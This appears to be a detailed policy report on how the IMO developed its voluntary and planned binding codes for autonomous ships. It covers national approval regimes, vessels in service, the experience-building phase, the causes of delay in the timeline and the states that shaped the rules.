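The main argument against the approach is that national approvals will differ. Flag States have already had trouble with goal-based rules in SOLAS. Bahamas, Panama, CLIA (the cruise lines' association) and others' *Proposal for a new output to review guidance* (2022) called for a review of the guidance on some of these rules, so that states would apply them uniformly and shipowners would compete on equal terms. Those rules were binding and came with guidance from the MSC, whereas the Code is voluntary and gives flag States more discretion, including over the criteria for approval and whether to accept a different approval process.

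Delegations raised the same problem at MSC 111 in a debate about gas carriers that burn new fuels. Flag States were to approve these ships using voluntary guidelines. According to the IMO, one view was that the guidelines would be only as effective as each flag State's rigour in applying them, and another was that countries might interpret them differently. In the debate on autonomous ships, delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships. A small registry may have nobody who can challenge a company's own risk assessment.

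Goal-based rules are also hard to verify. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* treats how well an approach is expected to match the regulator's objective as a fundamental consideration in choosing one. A goal of safe navigation matches the objective perfectly in its wording, but an inspector cannot measure it. An inspector can easily check whether steering gear meets a 28-second limit, but a ship can meet that limit and still steer badly.

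Performance tests can also mislead. Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, a company blog post, discusses a 2017 paper by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash on diesel emissions. Volkswagen's cars met the limits in official tests but polluted far more on the road, because their software recognised the test. Truck engines had caused a similar scandal in the 1990s. Developers could tune a ship's navigation software to its approval trials without intending to cheat. The Code reduces this risk by requiring full-scale trials and testing throughout the software's life, but the company writes the test plan that the flag State approves.

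Port inspectors will struggle to correct a weak approval. The ship's record would show them its limits and authorised departures from the rules, so they could see if it was sailing in too much wind. But the record does not include the test reports, so they could not judge whether the wind limit was sound. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS proposed letting port and coastal States obtain the ship's logged data on request. The adopted Code gives that right only to the flag State and marine investigation authorities.

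The IMO's audits of classification societies' rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers are a stronger model. They check those rules against goal-based standards. The audits do not settle every question, but they at least give other states specific findings to dispute. At MSC 111, for example, one delegation disputed the auditors' conclusion that Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia had corrected its use of wave data. The MASS Code has no equivalent, and no IMO body checks whether two flag States have approved similar ships to a similar standard.

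The objections are stronger against a binding code than against a first voluntary one, because port States would be expected to rely on certificates issued under a binding code. In the gas carrier debate, one delegation suggested a minimum set of core safety objectives, and another view was that the IMO should consider making key provisions binding once it had enough experience. Both ideas would suit autonomous ships. The IMO could keep the goals and add measurable expected performances where trials support them, starting with what happens when a ship with no crew loses its link.

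## How autonomous ships sail before binding rules exist

The container ship *Yara Birkeland* had been carrying fertiliser along the Norwegian coast for four years when the Code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, such ships had operated under experimental approvals and individual arrangements with flag States. These arrangements still matter, because the Code is voluntary and cannot by itself release a ship from SOLAS.

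### Where the permission comes from

Most of SOLAS applies only to international voyages. A ship that stays between ports in one country is therefore largely its own government's business, although COLREG and the SOLAS chapter on navigation still apply to it. For international voyages, SOLAS gives the flag State three ways to depart from a rule:

- Under regulation 5 of chapter I, it may accept an equivalent if trials or other evidence show it to be at least as effective.
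- Under regulation 4 of the same chapter, it may exempt a ship with novel features from rules on construction, fire protection, life-saving and radio that would seriously impede research into those features.
- Under regulation 3 of chapter V, it may relax the navigation rules for a particular ship if the voyage is so short, sheltered or free of hazards that applying them in full would be unreasonable or unnecessary.

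The third power favours short crossings close to land, where nearly all the early projects are. The second works only if the governments of the countries a ship visits accept its safety arrangements. The first crewless international crossings are therefore mostly a matter for neighbouring governments. Two North Sea states can agree on what a ship must do, but their agreement does not bind a third state whose port the ship later needs to enter.

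The IMO's own contribution before 2026 was a set of interim guidelines for trials, MSC.1/Circ.1604, which the MSC approved in June 2019. Under the guidelines, trials should be at least as safe, secure and clean as the existing rules require. Organisers should identify and reduce the risks, use qualified people on board and ashore, protect the systems against cyberattack and inform others whom the trial might affect. The guidelines set out principles and contain no technical requirements for the ship.

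Japan and Russia ran trials under the guidelines between 2019 and 2021 and reported on them to the MSC. In September 2019, for instance, the Japanese shipping company NYK tested a navigation program on the car carrier *Iris Leader* between China and Japan while the crew carried out their normal duties. The guidelines suit a week-long test much better than a ship that carries cargo several times a week for years while its owner gradually adds automation. A proposal to review the guidelines after the Code's adoption came up in a working group, but the group thought the matter was outside its remit, and MSC 111 left them unchanged.

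Private bodies supplied much of the technical detail. By 2021 some classification societies had published design criteria for autonomous ships, and manufacturers were applying industry standards. According to IMO (2021), Japan, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and IACS thought these standards might be adequate for the few ships then in use but probably not for larger ships in more places. BIMCO, a shipowners' association that writes standard contracts, was finishing one for managing autonomous ships. It told the MSC's working group that the contract might need adjusting because so few of these ships were in commercial service.

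### Norway's approach and some others

Norway has the best-documented national system. In IMO's *Ongoing MASS projects in Norway* (2024), the Norwegian government described several projects that the Norwegian Maritime Authority was approving one function at a time. An owner who wants to automate docking, for example, tests the function, has it evaluated and gets the authority's approval before using it. The number of people on board falls as more functions are approved.

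The authority joins a project very early. The offshore company DeepOcean first contacted it in 2021 about a small crewless vessel, and a project team was set up after the company submitted preliminary documents and a building notice. Officials then attended the workshops where the company identified hazards. For *Yara Birkeland*, the authority worked with the classification society DNV, which acted as a third party, and with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime and Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen that runs the ship's remote operations centre.

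Plans for a passenger ferry between Lavik and Oppedal are similarly cautious. The public roads administration asked bidders for more automation and required an assessment of each bid by the maritime authority. None of the bidders proposed a ferry without a crew, because of the work of looking after passengers. The winner, Fjord1, will start with an ordinary passenger ship certificate, then introduce automation and eventually a smaller crew. The authority is using the IMO's 2013 guidelines on approving alternatives and equivalents (MSC.1/Circ.1455), which are not specific to autonomy.

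This system gives officials detailed knowledge of each ship that they could not get from a certificate. It also takes a lot of their time, so a registry with thousands of ships and a small technical staff could not work this way.

Other governments have written separate rules:

- **Britain** has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels in the edition of its Workboat Code that came into force in December 2023. That code is for small commercial craft, under 24 metres in length. In June 2026 the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international maritime autonomous surface ships* (2026) asked British industry to contribute to the standards for larger ships.
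- **South Korea** has had a separate act on autonomous ships since January 2025. It allows the government to relax existing requirements, including those on crewing, for approved projects in designated waters.

The Norwegian method is to take an individual ship and identify the rules it cannot meet. The British annex sets conditions for a whole class of vessel, which is quicker for the owner of a standard survey boat. The Norwegian method suits large or unusual ships, because nobody yet knows what conditions to set for them.

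### What has actually sailed

The table shows the Norwegian projects as they stood in early 2024.

| Vessel | Length | Route or area | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yara Birkeland*, containers | 80 m | Porsgrunn to Brevik, about 8 nautical miles | 3 |
| *Marit* and *Therese*, lorry trailers | 67 m | Moss to Horten, about 6 nautical miles | 3 each |
| Reach Remote, two offshore vessels | 23.9 m | North Sea and elsewhere | None planned |
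| *Ocean Challenger*, offshore vessel | 24 m | Norwegian continental shelf | None planned |

The cargo ships were in service with people aboard. The offshore vessels were designed to sail with no one aboard, but the shipyards had not delivered them yet.

*Yara Birkeland* is the best-known of these ships, and removing its crew has proved difficult. Yara, a fertiliser producer, ordered it in 2017 to replace 40,000 lorry journeys a year. In 2021, Kongsberg's *First fully emission free container ship* announced a two-year test period, after which the ship would be certified as autonomous. The ship entered service in April 2022 and sailed three days a week with a minimal crew, according to Aasen's *The first electric autonomous ship ever*. In late 2023, the project manager told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the goal was to sail without a crew within two years, as reported in Maritime Danmark's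 *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. In March 2024, the ship still had three people on board.

By then the ship could dock, undock and cross by itself. The next planned step was to move one of the three crew members, the electrical technician, to the control centre in Horten. Kongsberg also planned a collision-avoidance system that would at first only advise the navigator. The grocery wholesaler ASKO's trailer ships, *Marit* and *Therese*, had reached about the same stage and could also moor automatically. ASKO intended to cut the crew from three to two, the captain and a navigator, once automatic charging worked.

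So the owners automated the repetitive work first and left people to avoid other traffic, which includes many pleasure boats in the Oslo fjord. In the scoping exercise's terms, all three ships were still at degree One, with a crew on board who could take control. The plan was for all three to sail from berth to berth with no crew on board, supervised from Horten, which would be degree Three if the operators there are in control.

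The two offshore projects skipped this gradual reduction. Reach Remote's vessels carry underwater robots that survey and repair seabed equipment, and have no living quarters. *Ocean Challenger* is similar and can stay out for up to 30 days. The vessels have no passengers or cargo to look after, and a 24-metre vessel does less damage in a collision than a container ship.

Their control rooms differ a good deal, though both ships were seeking approval from the same regulator. *Ocean Challenger* was to have one operator, who would be responsible for steering, lookout, radio and the engines and would control no other vessel. Reach Remote planned a team of three, with a vessel manager, an operator who takes the master's role and a technician. Reach Remote and *Yara Birkeland* share a centre in Horten that was built to control several ships for several owners at once. The IMO's joint working group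 had accepted that one master might be responsible for several ships, but had left open the conditions for such an arrangement.

The ships' fallback plans also differ. *Ocean Challenger* can hold its position, be towed or anchor, and at least two of these must be available in normal operation. Reach Remote has five options, including controlled drifting and returning home with reduced functions. *Yara Birkeland* has two fallback states and a last resort for each stage of its route, so its options near the port differ from those in the narrow passage. Norway did not report how often any of the ships had needed these fallbacks, a figure that would be useful to other regulators.

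Outside Norway, most activity still consists of trials. The second stage of Japan's MEGURI2040 project uses four ships and two remote operations centres and is meant to prepare the technology, rules and operating practice for commercial use. Russia has reported to the MSC on autonomous ships under its flag. In June 2026 the SEAMLESS research project demonstrated an autonomous voyage monitored by remote operators, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026). CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reported in August that Singapore's port authority and the survey company Ocean Infinity plan trials in the port's waters.

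Few of these vessels are the kind the IMO wrote the Code for. Norway's cargo ships sail between domestic ports, and its crewless vessels are well below the threshold of 500 gross tonnage. Governments may apply the Code to such vessels anyway, and unless they do, the IMO won't get much evidence about how the Code works.

### The interim guidelines that the majority did not want

The MSC could have issued safety guidance for these ships several years earlier. Some delegations proposed interim guidelines in May 2021, but the majority preferred to save the effort for the binding rules, which were at least six and a half years away. IMO's *Report of the Working Group* (2021) also records the difficulty of verifying technical provisions, for example on communication systems, before the IMO had any experience with them.

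Seven weeks later Japan, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and IACS tried again. They accepted that a binding code was essential, but pointed out that ships would be operating before it was complete. Their proposal was for non-binding guidelines at an early stage, in parallel with the code, which could later become part of it. The guidelines might cover:

- the intended conditions of operation,
- risk assessment,
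- goals and performance standards for the systems,
- voluntary certification, and
- the training of operators.

They expected the whole job to take six years and warned that autonomous ships might otherwise spread "in an unregulated manner".

The MSC began work on the code in 2022 and in 2026 adopted a voluntary version that covers all five of these subjects. This was in effect the set of guidelines that the majority had argued against five years earlier. The majority had aimed for binding rules in 2028, but these are now due in 2032, despite any effort saved by refusing guidelines.

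This doesn't prove that the minority was right. Drafting two texts at once might have taken even longer, and in 2021 the IMO knew very little about how these ships behaved. The feared spread of unregulated ships also hardly happened in Norway, where the larger ships kept their crews, sailed short distances and had a regulator watching each step.

The IMO lost evidence because of the delay. In 2021 the working group asked states and organisations to report their experience with autonomous ships, but there was no common form. Five years later, states were still sending papers of different kinds, and delegations at MSC 111 were asking for standardised reporting. A reporting form would have required no technical standards, and the MSC could have issued one in 2021 without taking much time from the binding code.

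### What the experience-building phase is for

The experience-building phase, which MSC 111 formally established, is supposed to supply the missing evidence. States and companies apply the voluntary Code and report what happened, the IMO analyses the reports, and the results go into the binding version. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, by the classification society DNV, calls the voluntary approach "strategic" because it leaves room to assess different designs while the safety rules mature. IACS, of which DNV is a member, also supports the phase, but it considers the absence of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships, and a shipowner deciding whether to invest would probably agree.

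The IMO has also left to the phase some matters that it did not settle before adoption. MSC 111 moved a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction into the phase, and the IMO is due to write its guidance on training remote operators during the same period. If the phase has to resolve many such matters, it will be less like a test of the Code.

MSC 111 had several designs for the phase before it, which IMO summarises:

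- **South Korea** proposed three stages modelled on the phase that the IMO ran for its convention on ballast water.
- **Japan** wanted the IMO to define the purpose first. It proposed a standard form and a feedback system with three categories.
- **Norway** and its co-sponsors drew on experience with other IMO instruments.
- **One Sea**, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping technology, wanted standardised data, a search for barriers to the technology's uptake and strict deadlines, so that the binding code would arrive on time.

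These plans are mostly compatible, since Japan's form could be used in the first of South Korea's stages. But One Sea's interest in barriers needs balancing, because companies will readily report rules that are too strict and have less reason to report ones lax enough to let a poor system through.

Delegations disagreed more about timing. One view at MSC 111 was that the 2030 target for adopting the binding code should not take precedence over the quality of the rules, which is hard to reconcile with One Sea's strict deadlines. Others worried about the burden on developing countries. Some wanted an analysis of whether communication networks have enough capacity, and wanted those networks overseen like the satellite and radio system for distress calls. The Cook Islands had asked what would happen to seafarers who lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries.

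The quality of the reports is the weakest point of all the plans. In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, a commentary for the industry body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh warns that the evidence could come mainly from "narrow, promotional trials" in controlled conditions. Shahbakhsh wants reports to include near misses, failed transfers of control and procedures that did not work, along with the place, the mode of operation, who was in control and whether the voyage was a trial or a commercial one. These details matter because a transfer of control that works in open water may fail in a crowded channel.

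A voluntary code doesn't require companies to report anything, and a company that described its near miss would help its competitors. Flag States could make reports a condition of the ship's MASS certificate. Publishing the reports without company names would make them less embarrassing.

### The ballast water precedent

Ships take on ballast water in one place and discharge it in another, which spreads organisms between seas. A 2004 convention limits what they may discharge. In IMO's *Structuring the experience-building phase associated with the BWM Convention* (2016), Canada, the Marshall Islands, South Korea and a professional body for marine engineers proposed three stages for the phase: gathering data, analysing it and reviewing the convention. They also wanted all ships to be protected from penalties during this time. The IMO set up the phase in 2017 and linked it to the "non-penalization"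 of ships that exceeded the discharge standard, as the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2018) told shipowners.

The experience-building phase for the Ballast Water Management (BWM) Convention has been slow. The IMO approved a plan for gathering data in April 2018 and revised it a year later. In September 2021, five industry bodies asked for more time so that the review would rest on sufficient data, according to IMO's *Proposal to extend the experience-building phase (EBP)* (2021). IMO's *Convention Review Plan for the experience-building phase associated with the BWM Convention* (2024) reports that the committee in charge considered the analysis in June 2022 and only then agreed in principle to draw up a plan for the review. IMO's *Proposal for converting the Interim guidance* (2026) shows that the review was still under way in March 2026, almost nine years after the phase began.

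Autonomous ships have much less time. The framework is due in December 2026, and IMO plans to start developing the binding code in 2028, based partly on the results of the phase. That leaves little more than a year for the first round of evidence. If the analysis took as long as it did for ballast water, it would reach the MSC in about 2031, after the code it is supposed to inform is due to be adopted.

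There are also fewer autonomous ships to learn from than there were ships under the ballast water convention, which was binding and required a large part of the world's fleet to install equipment or change its practice. Autonomous ships also differ from one another. But a small number of ships is easier to study in depth, and Norway's files on *Yara Birkeland* may be more useful than a thousand forms. A phase for autonomous ships could reasonably collect fewer reports than South Korea's model implies and examine each one more closely.

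### What MSC 112 has to settle

MSC 111 ran out of time before its working group could draft a framework for the phase. The task passed to MSC 112, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so at the start of December the Code had been in effect for five months without agreed rules for the phase. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the IMO to finalise the framework at that session.

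The draft instructions for the working group cover more than the framework. The group also has to:

- design a reporting template, including the data fields that the later analysis will need,
- specify the database that will hold the reports, and
- write requests to the six sub-committees that are to review the Code.

The session lasts five days, half the length of MSC 111, and the MSC will also consider amendments to SOLAS and to two codes on gas carriers and gas-fuelled ships. If the group can finish only part of this, it should do the template first. Shipowners can use a template to start recording voyages even without an agreed framework, and information that nobody records during the first trials will be hard to reconstruct later.

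## How long it took and where the time went

MSC 112 will open nine and a half years after MSC 98 accepted the scoping exercise in June 2017, and the binding code is due to take effect five years after that. The whole process should therefore take about fourteen and a half years, or 174 months. States took 47 months to complete the scoping exercise and another 60 to get from its results to the voluntary Code. The remaining 67 are for gaining experience with the Code, writing the binding version and waiting for it to take effect.

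### Planned and actual dates

The planned dates in the table are the earliest targets the MSC set.

| Step | Planned | Actual, or current plan |
|---|---|---|
| MSC 98 accepts the scoping exercise | – | June 2017 |
| MSC 100 approves the method | – | December 2018 |
| A working group settles the rule-by-rule ratings | by May 2020 | September 2019 |
| MSC 103 approves the results | 2020 | May 2021 |
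| MSC 104 accepts work on a code | – | October 2021 |
| MSC 105 approves a road map | April 2022 | April 2022 |
| The MSC adopts the voluntary Code | second half of 2024 | May 2026 |
| The MSC agrees a framework for the experience-building phase | first half of 2026 | December 2026 |
| The MSC adopts the binding code | first half of 2025 | by 1 July 2030 |
| The binding code takes effect | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2032 |

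An IMO road map is a plan of what each session should achieve. The first one for autonomous ships is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 105th Session* (2022). States were to adopt the voluntary code at MSC 109, in the second half of 2024, and the binding code at the next session, about six months later. This left a year to spare, because a code adopted by 1 July 2026 could still take effect in January 2028, which the scoping exercise's working group had named in 2021 as the earliest possible date. According to IMO, the road map's drafters knew it left little time to learn from the voluntary code, but they aimed for 2028 anyway.

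The MSC revised the road map in June 2023 and again in May 2024. The May 2024 version is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 108th Session*. According to Marine Link's summary, the MSC planned to adopt the voluntary code in May 2025, start work on the binding one in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030. In June 2025 it moved adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026.

The voluntary Code was therefore about 17 months late, and the binding one will be at least four years late. The second delay has a separate cause. The 2022 plan would have left a shipowner barely enough time to apply for approval under the voluntary Code before states adopted the binding one. In 2024 the MSC decided to put about five years between them. This was sensible, because six months would have produced almost no evidence. But it meant missing the cut-off for 2028, and the next date in the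 SOLAS cycle is 2032.

Since then the MSC has kept 2028 as the starting date for the binding code, so the further delay has shortened the experience-building phase. States will have 18 months with the voluntary Code before 2028, down from more than two and a half years under the 2024 plan.

### Whether 2032 is realistic

At MSC 111, several delegations said it was unrealistic to adopt the binding code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, and suggested 2036 instead. According to IMO, the working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target, which it might revisit. IMO's current road map includes an assessment of whether the code is mature enough, after which the MSC may change the date. For now, shipowners are being told 2032, the date in the *MSC 111 summary report* from Lloyd's Register, a classification society.

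The delegations that doubt 2032 have the better case. Since 2022 the MSC has met twice in even years and once in odd ones. On that schedule, it will have four sessions between the start of 2028 and the cut-off in July 2030. It must approve the draft at the third and adopt the code at the fourth, which leaves two sessions for most of the drafting. The voluntary Code took seven sessions and three additional meetings. This time the drafters will start from a finished text, but six sub-committees will be reviewing it for the first time.

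### Where the months went

The table divides the 174 months by what the IMO was doing, or plans to do.

| Phase | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the first discussion | June 2017 to May 2018 | 11 |
| Designing the review method | May to December 2018 | 7 |
| Reviewing the treaties | December 2018 to May 2020 | 17 |
| Pandemic delay | May 2020 to May 2021 | 12 |
| Agreeing on new work and a road map | May 2021 to April 2022 | 11 |
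| Drafting the voluntary Code | April 2022 to May 2026 | 49 |
| Applying the Code before binding work starts | May 2026 to January 2028 | 19 |
| Drafting and adopting the binding code | January 2028 to July 2030 | 30 |
| Waiting for entry into force | July 2030 to January 2032 | 18 |

The original task, reviewing the treaties, took only 17 months. Drafting the voluntary Code took much longer, though the drafters rarely met in person.

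The working groups met for roughly 87 days, or some 17 working weeks, over almost nine years. In May 2021 the MSC's working group met for five working days of an eight-day session. If a group had the same five days at each of the eleven sessions between 2018 and 2026 at which the MSC worked on the subject, that makes 55 days. The MSC's working group also met four times between sessions, for four days in September 2019, five in the autumn of 2025 and probably about five on each of the other two occasions, which adds about 19 days. The joint working group with the Legal and Facilitation Committees met three times, which adds 13 days at most.

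This leaves out the work officials did at home, where volunteers read the treaties and a correspondence group led by the Marshall Islands worked on the Code by email and video call. Nobody publishes those hours. But a correspondence group can only prepare a text, and states have to meet to agree on it. When they met, they often worked quickly. The group that met in autumn 2025 finished the chapter on manning and training in five days, apart from one point about STCW, and also finished related provisions in four other chapters.

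### Why the gaps were so long

Much of the waiting comes from the MSC's calendar. After its sessions in June 2017, June 2023 and June 2025, the committee did not meet again for about eleven months.

Paper deadlines take up part of each gap between sessions. Under the working rules in the 2022 report, a document of more than six pages must reach the Secretariat 13 weeks before the session, to allow time for translation into the IMO's three working languages. Comments on such a document are due nine weeks before, or seven if they are no longer than four pages. For MSC 112, the 13-week deadline is 14 September, less than four months after MSC 111 closed. The deadlines help delegations that work in French or Spanish and small ministries that need time to consult their experts. But if a government has an idea in October, the MSC will usually not discuss it until the following spring.

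The MSC also has many other subjects to deal with. In April 2022 it approved the road map for autonomous ships but ran out of time for maritime security, piracy, migration by sea and its method for assessing risk, and postponed all four to November. Autonomous ships were already favoured, and giving them more time would have left even less for the others. MSC 111 had 22 items on its agenda and held a roll-call vote on the safety of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The autonomous ships group had time to finish the Code but not to design the experience-building phase.

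Working with other committees slowed things further. The chairs of the three committees proposed the joint working group, and the Legal Committee agreed in March 2022 with an addition to the group's instructions, which it offered to drop if the others objected, to avoid delay. The MSC agreed in April, and the group still needed the consent of the Facilitation Committee in May and the Council in July. It first met in September, online, for three days, six months after the Legal Committee agreed, though nobody had been obstructive.

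The MSC also avoided depending on its own sub-committees while it wrote the voluntary Code. Under the 2022 road map, it was to consider when to involve them, and it eventually decided to wait until the Code was finished. It assigned six of them to the work in May 2026. Waiting probably made the voluntary Code faster to write, but it delayed the specialists' objections until the stage with the tightest deadline.

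### Which delays the IMO could have avoided

Governments had submitted 20 papers with the results of the second step for the May 2020 session, which the pandemic pushed back to November. The MSC then met online and deferred the subject again, to May 2021. When the working group took up the compiled results, it agreed on them after minor corrections. A small online meeting could have done this in the winter of 2020. The lost time had little effect on the final date, though, since 2028 was still within reach.

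**The break after the scoping exercise.** In 2017 the MSC had accepted only a review, so when the review ended, the IMO had no work item on autonomous ships and the working group could only ask for proposals. MSC 104 accepted a new item five months later but made a road map the first step, and MSC 105 approved the road map six months after that. The working group still could not agree which of several drafts to start from, so it passed all of them to the correspondence group, whose written report was not due until MSC 107 in 2023, two years after the review ended.

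The reason for treating the review and the code as separate items is that a review might find no need for new rules, which is roughly what the Legal Committee concluded about its own treaties. But by September 2019 the MSC's reviewers had finished rating the rules and knew that many of them had gaps. The MSC could have used the pandemic year to agree on a road map and a base text, on condition that the final results supported a code.

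**Most of the last year of drafting.** By June 2025 states had finished 24 of the draft's 25 chapters, according to IMO's *MSC 110th session*. The chapter on manning and training was still open, and the working group dealt with it between 29 September and 3 October. The next MSC session was more than seven months away. Some of that time was useful, because the draft still lacked forms for the certificates and used some terms inconsistently. But an extra session around the end of the year could have adopted the Code. The IMO does hold such sessions, and its marine environment committee held one less than two weeks after the working group finished. (That session, in October 2025, ended in a one-year adjournment, so an extra session does not guarantee a result.)

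An earlier adoption would not have brought the binding code forward, but states would have had several more months of experience before drafting it.

If the MSC misses the cut-off of 1 July 2030 by even one session, its cycle for new requirements would delay the binding code by four years, until 2036. The cycle is only MSC guidance, meant to spare shipyards and crews from new requirements every year. That reason is weak for a chapter that would apply to a small number of autonomous ships and not to conventional ones. The MSC could decide now that the new chapter may take effect outside the cycle, for example 18 months after adoption. States that want more time could then ask for one more year instead of four.

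The experience-building phase is different, and calling it a delay would be a mistake unless the IMO fails to collect evidence during it.

Other delays are justified too. The 18 months between adoption and entry into force give governments time to object and to change their own laws. Time for translation and deadlines for submitting papers keep smaller states in the process. Together, these reasons explain why the IMO could not have finished in two or three years, but not why it took fourteen.

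### Faster and slower rules at the IMO

Three other IMO instruments show how much the pace can vary.

| Instrument | Work began | Adopted | In force | Months from adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and port security code | November 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 19 |
| Polar Code | 2009 | November 2014 | January 2017 | 26 |
| Ballast water convention | 1990s | February 2004 | September 2017 | 163 |
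| Binding code for autonomous ships | June 2017 | by July 2030 (planned) | January 2032 (planned) | 18 |

The adoption date given for the Polar Code is for its safety provisions. The marine environment committee adopted the pollution provisions in May 2015.

Most of the delay in the ballast water convention came after its adoption. As a new treaty, it could take effect only a year after 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had formally accepted it, and reaching that threshold took more than twelve years. The binding code for autonomous ships will avoid this wait because it will be an amendment to SOLAS.

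The Polar Code is the closest match. It is also partly goal-based, and a separate SOLAS chapter makes it binding. The MSC accepted the work in 2009 with a target of 2012, and adopted the safety provisions about five and a half years later, in 2014. The voluntary Code for autonomous ships took about four and a half years from acceptance, so this was not slow by IMO standards.

The Polar Code also followed voluntary guidelines, which the IMO issued for ships in Arctic ice in 2002 and replaced in 2009 with guidelines for both polar regions. Going from the first voluntary text to binding rules took about 14 years. That step is due to take less than six years for autonomous ships. The whole process for autonomous ships is so long because the IMO began with a four-year review.

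### Why the security code was fast

The IMO wrote the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The code requires ships and ports to assess their security risks, appoint security officers and follow an approved security plan. The IMO's Assembly called for a review of its security measures in November 2001. Thirteen months later a conference of SOLAS parties adopted the code, which took effect in July 2004, less than three years after the attacks.

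Political pressure was the most obvious reason. Governments agreed that ships and ports were vulnerable, and the United States was preparing its own law on port security, which it passed in November 2002. Shipping states could accept a common standard or risk American requirements they had no part in writing. No government has put comparable pressure on the IMO over autonomous ships. Most states have no such ships under their flag, and a state that wants to try them can do so in its own waters.

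The measures, such as guards, access controls, identity checks and security plans, were also already in use at airports and military bases, so the drafters did not need trials to find out whether they worked. Autonomous ships have no comparable record of use.

The remaining reasons are procedural, and the IMO could use the same procedures again. It held extra working meetings in February and September 2002 instead of leaving the subject to the MSC's ordinary sessions. It also set the conference date in advance, so governments had to settle their differences by December. SOLAS allows a conference of its parties to adopt amendments, and tacit acceptance then applies as usual, so the code did not have to wait years for ratifications.

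The drafters also divided the code into a binding Part A and an advisory Part B. When states could not agree on a detail, they could put it in Part B and still meet the deadline.

Moving quickly caused problems. Many ports had no approved security plan on the day the code took effect, and having a plan did not always make a port more secure. The case for collecting evidence first is stronger for crewless ships, because a weak approval standard could stay with the ships approved under it for 25 years, whereas a wrong rule on guards is easy to correct.

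Still, the division into two parts would suit autonomous ships. By 2030 states could adopt binding rules where they already agree, such as on a responsible human master for every ship, certificates, the steps of the approval process and incident reporting. Provisions that need numbers, such as those on detecting other vessels or losing the link to shore, could remain guidance until trials provide them. That would give the drafters a realistic task for the few sessions they have, without forcing them to choose between the 2032 date and good evidence.

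## Who shaped the rules

No government pressed the IMO over autonomous ships as the United States had over port security, so the work fell to whoever volunteered. IMO documents record who made proposals, carried out reviews, and chaired and attended meetings. They suggest that the rules were shaped mainly by a small group of northern European and East Asian governments, the classification societies, and the officials who prepared the texts. The documents contain little about private bargaining and often leave speakers unnamed, so they show who drafted the rules more clearly than who persuaded whom.

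### The nine sponsors

Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed the review in February 2017. In IMO's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2017), they argued that it was unclear how existing treaties applied to autonomous ships and that differing national rules might hamper innovation. They expected the ships to be in full commercial use within a decade and estimated that the review would take four MSC sessions. It took four, not counting the online session that postponed the subject.

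The sponsors also set the question. They wanted the MSC to identify rules that barred crewless ships, rules that did not apply to them, and rules that might need amending. These groups became categories A, D and C on the reviewers' form, almost word for word. Reviewers using them looked for rules that got in the way of autonomous ships. The form had no space to assess whether the ships would be safe enough to justify changing the rules.

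A month later, five of the nine states joined Singapore, Sweden and IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, on a companion paper about automation and digital technology, IMO's *Impact of new and advancing technologies to maritime transport* (2017). Eight of the nine were among the twelve states that co-sponsored IMO's *Plan of approach for the scoping exercise* (2018) with IMarEST and an association of marine contractors.

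New work at the IMO starts with a proposal, which any member state may make. But some of the states that proposed the work on autonomous ships had companies waiting for the rules. Yara and Kongsberg announced the *Yara Birkeland* project in Norway in May 2017, and the Japanese company NYK was testing its navigation program at sea in 2019.

### The reviewers

Twelve states led the 21 reviews in the IMO's list of volunteers. "Supported" in the table means the state helped another state with its review.

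| State | Led | Supported | Subjects led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | 4 | Fire, cargo, dangerous goods, bulk carriers, compliance audits, fishing crews' training, containers |
| Finland | 3 | 1 | Safety measures, security, polar waters |
| India | 2 | 0 | Load lines and their protocol |
| France | 2 | 0 | Construction; search and rescue (with Spain) |
| China | 1 | 12 | Navigation |
| Spain | 1 | 3 | Search and rescue (with France) |
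| Liberia | 1 | 2 | Tonnage |
| Turkey | 1 | 1 | Radio |
| United States | 1 | 1 | Training (STCW) |
| Marshall Islands | 1 | 0 | Collisions (COLREG) |
| Netherlands | 1 | 0 | Life-saving |
| Norway | 1 | 0 | Safety management |

China worked on 13 of the 21 reviews, more than any other state, although it had not sponsored the proposal. Five of the sponsors together led 13 reviews. Britain and Estonia, also sponsors, did not lead or support any, though Britain commented on other states' entries. Nigeria and Liberia were the only African states to take part, and no Latin American state did.

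The only non-government supporter was IACS, the classification societies' association, which helped Japan with fire safety. No seafarers' body is on the list. Under the IMO's method, only member states could conduct reviews, but a government could ask a union or a captains' association for help, as Japan asked IACS.

States that led a review had real influence because they chose the assumptions, wrote the reasons and revised the entry after comments. Japan based its fire and cargo reviews on the assumption that a person ashore would supervise even a fully autonomous ship. Other members could disagree, but each could make only one short comment per entry.

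### Attendance, chairs and the Secretariat

When the MSC's working group met in May 2021 to finish the exercise, 58 member states attended, about a third of the membership, according to the IMO's report of the meeting. Seven were African, and the Marshall Islands was the only Pacific island state. Six intergovernmental bodies and 25 non-governmental ones also sent observers. Most of the 25 represented industries or professions, including shipowners, oil companies, cruise lines, container carriers and shipbuilders. The ITF represented seafarers' unions, IFSMA represented ships' captains, and maritime pilots and harbour masters had their own associations there. The Advisory Committee on Protection of the Sea was the only body there that mainly represented environmental interests.

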